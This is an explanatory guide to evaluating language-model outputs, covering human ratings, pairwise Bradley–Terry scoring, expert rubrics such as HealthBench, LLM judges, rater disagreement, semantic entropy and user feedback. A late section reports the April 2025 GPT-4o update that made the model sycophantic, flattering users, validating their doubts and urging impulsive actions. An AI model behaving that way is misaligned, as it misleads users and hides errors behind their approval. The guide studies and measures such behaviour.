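S6 in the charging answer, "On a machine that stays on a desk, I would leave the limit on," is a preference, so evidence cannot settle it. Jokes, stories, tone and contested political questions pose the same problem. No test can show how often such output is correct for everyone, but a developer can measure how many people like it, who they are, and how well it meets written standards.

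### Removing what is still checkable

Suppose a user asks for a funny two-minute toast for a sister's wedding, with no mention of her first marriage. Humour is a matter of taste, but a program can count the words to check the length, and any reader can see whether the toast mentions the first marriage or gets the sister's name wrong. A toast that breaks a stated constraint fails even if it is funny.

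Advice usually contains facts too, which the developer can check as claims. It may also omit a fact that might lead the user to choose differently. For S6, one such fact is that a laptop with the limit on has a fifth less charge when it leaves the desk.

It is best to remove these parts before asking for opinions, because raters do not reliably separate them from their general impression. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers sometimes valued length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy. They also confused criteria, and some gave a good score with a negative comment.

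### Absolute ratings

With absolute ratings, people score one output at a time.

1. Choose one quality, such as humour, and describe what each point on the scale means.
2. Show each output to several raters in random order, without revealing which system wrote it.
3. Keep every rating as well as the average.

Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish the quality being judged, how it is measured, and the standard that counts as good enough. For the toast, these could be humour, a rating from 1 to 5, and a rule that at least 70 percent of raters give a 4 or 5. When a team says its ratings "don't work", the problem could be with any of the three.

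Ratings are easy to collect, and they can show that every output is bad. Their main weakness is that people use the same scale differently. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. Every reader gave each model a higher average than the students, but the gap ranged from 9 to 31 points, and the readers ranked the models differently. They agreed more on total scores than on creativity or natural phrasing.

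LLM judges are a poor substitute for people on subjective tasks. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge scored stories without knowing who had written them. People found the human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but the LLM judge strongly favored the AI stories. It gave every AI story a perfect score on several qualities, including originality, so those scores could not separate a good AI story from a weak one. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, LLM ratings match human ones well for ranking story-writing systems, but only weakly or moderately for single stories. A developer might therefore use LLM ratings to compare two versions of a product, but not to choose which story to show a user.

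### Pairwise preference

Many people find it easier to say which of two toasts is funnier than to give either one a number.

1. Give two systems the same request.
2. Show both outputs without names, and vary which one comes first.
3. Ask the rater to choose one or call it a tie.
4. Convert the votes into a score for each system.

The usual method for the last step is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a score θᵢ and assumes that

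P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Suppose that assistant A wins 60 of 80 votes against B, and B wins 40 of 60 against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so its score is ln 3 = 1.10 higher. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so its score is ln 2 = 0.69 higher. Only the differences matter, so C's score can be 0, which puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.79. The model then predicts how A would do against C, although nobody has compared them:

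P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.79) ≈ 0.86

When every pair has votes, one set of scores may not fit all the votes exactly, so software finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely. LMArena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous replies, ranks models this way.

A preference does not show that either output is good, since one of two bad toasts can still be better than the other. Comparing every pair also quickly becomes more work as the number of outputs grows. Ten outputs need ten ratings from each rater, but they form 45 pairs.

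### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric replaces one general question with many narrow ones. Experts write criteria for a particular request and assign points to each, with negative points for content the reply should avoid. A person or an LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. ClinConsensus has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. It gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them, so a model can't get a good average score by meeting only a few criteria in each case.

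*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 content to avoid. GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request. When the researchers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on a sample of other replies, its macro-F1 was 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 in the original HealthBench study. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes the 0.709 figure as close to the level of agreement between physicians.

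However, the physicians' grades cover only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. About 85 percent of the criteria in the AI Overviews study were specific to one conversation, so the agreement figure provides little information about them. Perfect agreement would be unrealistic anyway. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites the ER-Reason study, in which physicians gave the final diagnosis exactly the same score only 52.6 percent of the time.

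*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a successor to HealthBench released in April 2026, uses conversations between physicians and ChatGPT about care, documentation and research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The benchmark has 525 cases, and its score is adjusted for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Hicks and colleagues made difficult cases about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, and in about a third of the cases physicians were trying to make the model fail. The scores therefore do not estimate how often a clinician gets a bad reply in ordinary use. Physicians also answered every case, with web access and no time limit, and a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored higher. Using one agreed rubric per case makes grading simpler, but the score then does not reflect any remaining disagreement among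 the physicians.

Agreement between raters can vary widely across the criteria in one rubric, and a single average would hide this. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support replies on three criteria. Their kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse", though the true value for "Endorse" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

The quality of the rubric matters as much as the quality of the grader. In *RubricBench* (2026), people using human-written rubrics chose the better of two answers 92 percent of the time. With rubrics written by Gemini, they did so only 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

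An LLM judge's verdicts may also depend too little on the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the replies unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 17 percent did in one set of replies and 32 percent in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the test is practical to run on any judge.

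### Scoring a report alone or against another

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is better to score long research reports separately or to compare them, using 360 reports by nine AI systems on 40 questions in Chinese and English. One question was about Japan's market for elderly consumers. One report might estimate total demand up to 2050, while another might describe what different groups of older people buy. Both answer the question, so they could score the same on a checklist of requirements, even though one may be much more useful to a particular reader.

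The researchers therefore wrote two kinds of criteria and fixed them before grading. An LLM judge used 776 of them to score reports individually from 1 to 5, for example on whether a spending estimate stated its assumptions. It used the other 323 to compare two reports, for example on the value of their analyses, and saw each pair in both orders. A human reviewer also read 80 pairs without knowing which system had written each report, and chose a winner or a tie for each pair.

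| What the judge used | Matched the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Separate scores only | 62 of 80 |
| Comparisons only | 66 of 80 |
| Both | 69 of 80 |
| A direct choice between the full reports | 67 of 80 |

These differences are too small to show which method is best. In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, the researchers had an AI system rewrite 40 reports to make them better, worse, or different but equally good, and people confirmed the direction of each change. In this test, the separate-score method covered the same criteria as the combined one.

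| Change to the report | Separate scores recognized it | Separate scores and comparisons recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Worse | 14 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Equally good | 29 of 39 | 26 of 39 |

A likely reason is that a modest improvement does not raise a report's score from 4 to 5, but the judge can see it when shown both versions. For each method, the researchers used its results on these same reports to choose how large a score gap counted as a change, so both methods would probably do worse on new reports. Even the combined method missed more than half of the reports that had become worse.

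The main limitation is that all 80 preferences came from one reviewer, who belonged to the project team. The results show how well the judge predicts that person's choices, which may differ from other readers'. The judge also missed all seven of the reviewer's ties. Swapping the order of two reports reversed the winner in 6.5 percent of its judgments. In a small pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, all 20 such reversals on readability favored whichever report came first.

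A developer who needs to know whether an output is good enough to release should score it on its own. Comparing outputs works better for deciding whether a new version improves on the old one.

### Why raters disagree

When two people give the same toast a 1 and a 5, one of them may have rated it carelessly, they may have understood the scale differently, or they may have different tastes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences in which people disagreed on more than 30 percent of the items. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone.

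Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects. They recommend matching the remedy to the cause, and they add two causes to the three above. The item may lack the information a rater needs, or the rater may be the wrong kind of person for the task. For example, an AI-generated vote is useless in a survey of human taste, even if it matches the majority.

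| Cause | Typical sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | A rater contradicts their own earlier scores | Repeat some items later | Give feedback or retrain the rater |
| Unclear criterion | Disagreement clusters on one criterion, and raters explain it differently | Discuss a pilot batch and rewrite the criterion | Keep the new wording if agreement improves |
| Different tastes | Raters repeat their own scores but differ from each other | Compare repeated scores and reasons after clarifying the criteria | Keep the disagreement and report it |

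Repeating items is the most useful of these tests. Suppose three people rate a toast twice, a month apart. One gives it 5 and 5, another 1 and 1, and the third 5 and 1. The first two probably differ in taste, while the third was careless or undecided. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey that found this kind of test in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

A rater with stable scores may still have poor judgment, because they can misread a criterion the same way twice. Asking raters for their reasons helps catch this, and so does measuring agreement for each criterion, as in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026). In that study, a researcher who had not spoken with the community members behind the rubrics tried to apply them, and agreement was particularly low for pictures of guide canes. Some criteria left out visual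 details that the community members had used in their judgments.

Some wording makes graders more likely to disagree. In *Autorubric* (2026), graders disagreed on 28 percent of the criteria about critical analysis and 15 percent of those that required a list of items, though the list criteria had only 27 judgments.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a sensible process in which the researchers used about 50 pilot items to find unclear rules, rewrote the guidelines and then had five people label each item independently. They argue that the remaining disagreement was real because all five raters chose different labels only about 1 percent of the time. That is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4 percent of the time.

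Mistaking why raters disagree can also be unfair to them. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale probably came from the task.

### What an average hides

In this invented example, ten people rate each of three toasts from 1 to 5.

| Toast | Number of ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Average | Variance | Opposition index |
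|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.64 |

Toasts A and B have the same average rating, but everyone finds A mediocre, while half the audience loves B and the other half hates it. A developer might rewrite A and offer B only to people who like its style of humour.

Variance measures how widely the ratings are spread. The opposition index, from Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, measures how far the audience has split into two camps:

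index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

On a five-point scale, P_low is the share of 1s and 2s, P_mid the share of 3s and P_high the share of 4s and 5s. The index is 1 when ratings are split evenly between the two ends. It is easy to compute from five ratings, but with so few, changing one rating can move it a lot. Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict disagreement from the text alone. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was only 0.29 to 0.45, and the models often underestimated disagreement on the most divisive items, so a developer still needs human raters.

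Pairwise scores have the same weakness. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two audiences choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60 percent of users rank the models from a to f, and 40 percent rank them in reverse. In the second, tastes are more mixed, and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. In both audiences, the alphabetically earlier model wins 60 percent of the votes in every pairing, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking, a to f. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second audience will find their favorite, but 40 percent of the first audience will find only the three models they like least.

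Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for a list of the top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any single unlisted model to every model on the list. The first audience's top-three list fails this test because 40 percent prefer f to all three listed models, which is above the limit of 33 percent. In a simulation based on LMArena votes, the standard ranking's top five failed when users with similar requests also had similar tastes. Real votes could not show whether the ranking fails in practice, because each user compares only a few models. A simpler precaution is to record who voted and what they were asking for, then publish the results for each group.

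Averaging can also make a judge look better than it is. In the study of emotional support, two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of the two experts, even though the experts' kappa with each other on "Endorse" was 0.40. The average cancels part of each expert's personal variation, so this does not mean the judges were better than the experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same effect in ratings of code summaries and similar texts. A developer who reports agreement should therefore give separate figures for items people agreed on and items they did not.

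### Criteria that change as raters see more outputs

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to outputs they have seen (*RubricCraft*, 2026). Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in 2024. For example, someone grading wedding toasts may not think to forbid jokes about the groom's mother until a toast contains one. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool based on this observation. Attune starts with scored outputs and looks for features that the outputs in one score group share and the other groups lack.

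Criteria drawn from a set of outputs can favor those outputs. To prevent this, a developer can revise the criteria during a pilot, then freeze them and grade new outputs. If a serious fault appears later that no criterion covers, the developer can add a criterion for it and grade everything again.

Standards can also shift between two rounds of an experiment. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and the participants did not know it would be repeated. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, and the reliability of the repeated scores was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. One person's score would have to change by more than about 4.4 points to clearly exceed the noise.

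Between rounds, the team had adjusted its system to the first set of ratings. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after a correction for the change in the repeated idea's score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human standards drift. Their data are stronger evidence of noise than of drift, because the average rise in the repeated idea's score could be due to chance and the importance participants gave to each quality stayed the same. Subtracting a noisy correction can also hide a real gain. Even so, a repeated item takes little effort to include and gives some protection against mistaking more generous raters for a better product.

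### Whether "veracity" applies at all

One view is that only factual claims can be true or false, so a measure of veracity should cover S5 and ignore S6. This keeps the measure clear and stops developers from presenting their own preferences about tone or politics as a test of truth.

The opposing view is that an answer can also be right or wrong in its balance, its stated uncertainty and its fit to the user. In their audit of research agents, for example, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted one-sided answers to debate questions as a fault. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty among the improvements in a new model. A reply that calls a treatment certain to work when the evidence is mixed misleads the user, even if the treatment happens to work.

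The second view is convincing for stated uncertainty, which can be tested against evidence. If an assistant says "probably" in 100 replies and is right in only 40, the word is wrong. Fit can also be tested when the user has stated a need. For example, a $900 plan does not fit a $500 budget. Without a stated need, a reply can only suit the user more or less well.

Balance is harder to judge. Giving equal space to both sides would mislead on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, but may be right on whether voting should be compulsory. Someone has to decide which questions are open, and users' votes don't settle that. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found 81 political prompts on LMArena where users chose between a balanced reply and a one-sided one. The balanced reply won 46 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

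A developer who holds either view of the word can report factual errors separately from the rubric score. Otherwise, high marks for tone and balance could offset a false statement.

### A rubric for S6

The rubric below applies to S6 together with the rest of the reply, and assumes that S5 has already passed its own check.

| Criterion | Points | Original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a choice and says when it applies | +3 | Met, "a machine that stays on a desk" |
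| Gives a reason | +2 | Met by S5 |
| Mentions the cost, which is less time away from the charger | +2 | Not met |
| Leaves the decision to the user | +1 | Met, "I would" |
| Ignores something the user said about how they use the laptop | −4 | Absent |
| Promises a specific gain in battery life without evidence | −3 | Absent |

The original reply earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. Adding "Switch it off before a day away from the charger, or you will start with a fifth less charge" would earn the other two. The reply "Always leave the limit on, because it doubles your battery's life" earns two points for giving a reason but loses three for the promise, for a total of −1 point.

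Two raters can disagree about whether to leave the limit on and still give the same score, because no criterion covers that choice. If their scores differ, the developer can see which criterion they disagreed on. To find out which advice users prefer, the developer can run a pairwise vote and count people who work at a desk separately from people who travel.

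## Signals of error when nothing can be checked directly

A support assistant may write thousands of replies a day, far more than anyone can compare with a manual, a test laptop or a rubric. Developers also have indirect evidence that is easier to collect. A model's answers to the same question often vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and users may complain, repeat themselves or leave. These signs can help a developer decide which replies to check, but they don't prove that a reply is right or wrong.

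### Semantic entropy

A model asked the same question several times tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but a detail it has made up often changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such arbitrary errors confabulations. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D.

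Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording, because comparing wording would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Let p be the share of samples in a group, and add up over all the groups:

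H = −Σ p ln p

H is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more groups. Its maximum for k samples is ln k, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by ln k to get a score between 0 and 1.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. The models tested are old, but the method is still a common baseline.

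The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some of its answers were "1998" while others were "October 1, 1998." The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups, and the model appeared uncertain even though both answers were correct.

### Three valid fixes and one repeated mistake

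High entropy shows that the answers vary, and low entropy shows that they agree. Neither shows whether they are right. Suppose a developer asks an assistant ten times how to make the laptop charge fully, and three fixes work: the power app, the firmware menu and a "charge to full" button. Four samples name the app, three the menu and three the button. The entropy is

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

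The table compares this with two other invented sets of ten samples, which form 45 pairs.

| Ten samples | H | Pairs that differ | Pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 name the app, 3 the menu and 3 the button (all work) | 1.09 | 33 | 0 |
| 10 say to replace the battery (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 say the limit can be switched off, 5 say it is permanent | 0.69 | 25 | 25 |

A developer who reviewed the answers with the highest entropy first would start with the ten correct ones and end with the ten wrong ones. Counting contradictions puts the third set first, and at least some of the answers in that set must be wrong for any one laptop. This works better than counting differences because two valid repairs can differ without contradicting each other. But it cannot detect the repeated mistake either.

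### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Another signal is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Long answers get low values simply because they have more tokens, so software often uses an average per token.

This measure also penalizes questions with several right answers. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each gets 1/N, and the usual uncertainty score, −ln p, equals ln N. With three working fixes, the score is 1.10 even though any fix the model gives would work. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities.

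The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In one common version, the model answers first and then states the probability that its answer is right. This can be tried with any model, but some models are much better at it than others.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how well these signals work on different kinds of question. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that omits a detail the model needs. They applied 16 methods to five models. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is about 0 if using a score to reject answers works no better than rejecting them at random, and 1 if it rejects all the wrong answers first.

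| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse when a question had several right answers, although the models answered about as many of these questions correctly. However, 4 of the methods on one small model and 7 on another did slightly better. Results for stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In a limited test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the signals also got worse when questions had several answers or lacked a detail.

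Samples can agree on a wrong answer when a question is ambiguous. Models usually pick one reading consistently, so ten samples may all name Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia even if the user meant the US state. Researchers call variation caused by the question aleatoric uncertainty, and variation caused by gaps in the model's knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that agreement between samples is guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty. The paper proposes estimating how ambiguous each question is and adjusting the uncertainty score before using it to reject answers.

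### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model makes every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers were all wrong and meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

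| Signal | AUROC for errors that vary | AUROC for self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

(The ranges cover four models and two question sets.) The low figures for semantic entropy follow almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The entropy of those errors is close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little. The weakness of token probabilities is more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could, in principle, catch a repeated error if the model assigns it a low probability. In practice, an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability.

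Agreement among samples is a weaker sign of correctness on some questions than on others. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models learn such misconceptions from people and repeat them consistently. Training models to follow instructions can also make their answers more uniform, so the answers may vary little even when the models are uncertain, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).

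A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They then trained a small classifier on the second model's internal state as it read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors, from 0.75 to 0.82 in one typical case.

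Developers who cannot see a model's internals can ask a model from another company the same question and look for contradictions. The 9.6 percent result came from a comparison in which the Llama model was five times as large as the other, so this method probably works less well when the two models are equally capable. It also won't catch a popular myth that both models learned, because they will agree on it.

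### Claims in longer answers

In a long reply, some claims may be stable and others may change from sample to sample. The simplest claim-level method extracts the claims from one reply and checks each against other replies to the same prompt:

confidence in a claim = average probability that a sampled reply entails it

If four of ten sampled replies clearly support a claim and the others do not, its score is about 0.4.

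In February 2026, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared this method with more complex ones. The researchers used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models each wrote one reply and ten further samples for each prompt. An LLM then labeled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, using the best version of each method.

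| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| See how many samples support the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Map which samples support which claims, and measure how central each claim is | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turn the claim into a question and see whether the answers agree | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Counting supporting samples scored within 0.01 of the best method in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and it needs less computation than mapping the claims. Five samples were nearly as good as ten. Stated confidence did better than the question method but worse than counting samples or mapping claims.

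The question method fails mainly because many questions have several right answers. To check the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, software might ask, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so different answers can all be true. Asking for all her professions removes this problem. Similarly, a developer could ask the support assistant to list every way to switch off the charge limit on a named laptop, then compare the lists.

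The study partly supports counting contradictions. When software asked questions about single claims, checking for contradictions between the answers was the best measure in eight of the ten combinations, though its AUROC was rarely above 0.6. When software compared claims with full replies, counting support worked better than counting contradictions in all ten. A likely reason is that other samples usually omit an invented detail rather than contradict it.

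The meaning of an omission therefore depends on the task. If only one biography in ten mentions a prize, there is some reason to doubt it. But if only one repair answer in ten mentions the firmware menu, the others may have stopped after giving another fix that works. It is better to count support for facts that every good answer should include, and contradictions for alternative solutions.

The researchers also used the scores to edit replies. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72 to about 90 percent. But those figures imply that about 54 percent of the removed claims were correct:

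2 × 0.72 − 0.90 = 0.54

A low score is a good reason to check a claim, but not to delete it. The scores are also unreliable as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the claim has an 80 percent chance of being right.

### What users reveal

Users can notice errors that the model makes every time, because they have the laptop in front of them. The table lists which users each kind of signal leaves out and what could cause the signal other than an error.

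| Signal | Who is missing | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | People who don't rate, and those who have yet to discover an error | A friendly tone, or anger at the company's policy |
| A correction in the next message | People who don't know the right answer, or who leave | The user is wrong, or has added a new requirement |
| The same question again | People who gave up or asked someone else | The user wants a shorter answer, or has the problem on another device |
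| Leaving the conversation | Dissatisfied people who keep trying | The answer worked, or something interrupted the user |
| Confirmation that the problem is solved | People who don't reply to a follow-up, and those whose fault returns later | The fault cleared by itself, or another repair fixed it |

A user leaving the conversation is the hardest signal to interpret, because people stop writing both when their problem is solved and when they give up. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count silence as approval. Its software turns programming conversations into checklists for testing models. Of 2,851 checklist items, 2,595 came from users' instructions and only 256 from their feedback on replies. Feedback may thus supply few test items, but each describes something a real user found good or bad.

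### How noisy is user feedback?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Yuhan Liu, Zhang and Choi, July 2025) examines feedback in two large collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. The researchers annotated 109 conversations by hand. Feedback was common, particularly in longer conversations, but little of it was positive. Most of the rest were corrections, complaints, rephrasings and requests for more information.

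Praise was a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o mini labeled every user message, it found 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but the two human annotators also disagreed sometimes, with a kappa of 0.60 for the exact type of feedback.

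The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. For each LMSYS request that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers, one using the complaint and one without it. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, rated the answer that used the complaint higher only 19 percent of the time. That rose to 48 percent when the reward model's input included the complaint.

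Training on the new answers gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues used WildChat to train one copy of a small model, Vicuna-7B, on each kind of answer. The copy trained on feedback-based answers scored higher than the other on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions (6.86 versus 6.38), but lower on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder (23.4 versus 28.0). The researchers concluded that feedback helps explain what users want but is a noisy basis for training.

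### The reply from September 2026

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback improves answers but automatic judges fail to recognize the improvement. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without feedback.

One test used 2,000 answers in which a model had planted an error, such as swapping cause and effect, and written simulated feedback about it. The other used 1,000 cases from real conversations. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, then compared the two revisions directly. The last column covers the decisive cases, where only the revision with feedback had solved the problem.

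| Test | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Decisive cases where the judge preferred the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% of 574 |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

In the remaining decisive cases, the judge chose the unrepaired answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favor style changes over content corrections. They also found that a model judges less accurately when it could not solve the problem itself. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the smaller model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72 percent for errors it could fix only with feedback.

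The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers compared human labels with the judge's decisions about whether a complaint had been dealt with. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. A rare label can partly explain a low kappa, but agreement this poor leaves real doubt about which cases were decisive. In some of the judge's apparent failures in the 34 percent result, the "repaired" answer may have been no better.

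A revision that addresses a user's complaint may still be wrong, because the user may be mistaken. The human annotators also could not rule out that a revision had introduced new errors. The researchers kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which excludes, for example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classed 47.9 percent of the real feedback as applying to everyone.

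Both studies found that automatic raters often prefer answers written without feedback. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the feedback adds little, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues blamed the raters. The planted errors support blaming the raters, because the correct fixes are known and the judge still missed many of them. But the feedback in that test was simulated by a model that knew exactly what was wrong, so it was cleaner than what users write, and real feedback is probably less useful than the test suggests.

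The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. On a smaller sample of planted errors, telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49 to about 60 percent, while telling it how to fix the error raised the rate to 81 percent. Corrections are therefore more useful than a thumbs-down for finding out what went wrong, and a high rating from an LLM judge is not a good reason for a developer to dismiss a specific complaint about a reply.

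### When approval rewards agreement

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because of the positive results. On April 28 it began to restore the earlier version.

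OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account lists several changes that may have contributed and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. OpenAI did not report how many factual errors the update caused. But the episode shows that users can approve of a version that behaves worse, and their approval could hide errors. For example, a user convinced that their laptop needs a new battery may give a thumbs-up to "You're right, replace it" but not to the correct advice about a setting.

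OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful, since it usually means something went wrong. It makes sense to treat complaints as a reason to check a reply, but not praise as evidence that a reply is accurate.

### Choosing which outputs to review

| Signal | Troubleshooting | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Samples differ | Weak, because several fixes may work | No use, because two good wedding toasts should differ |
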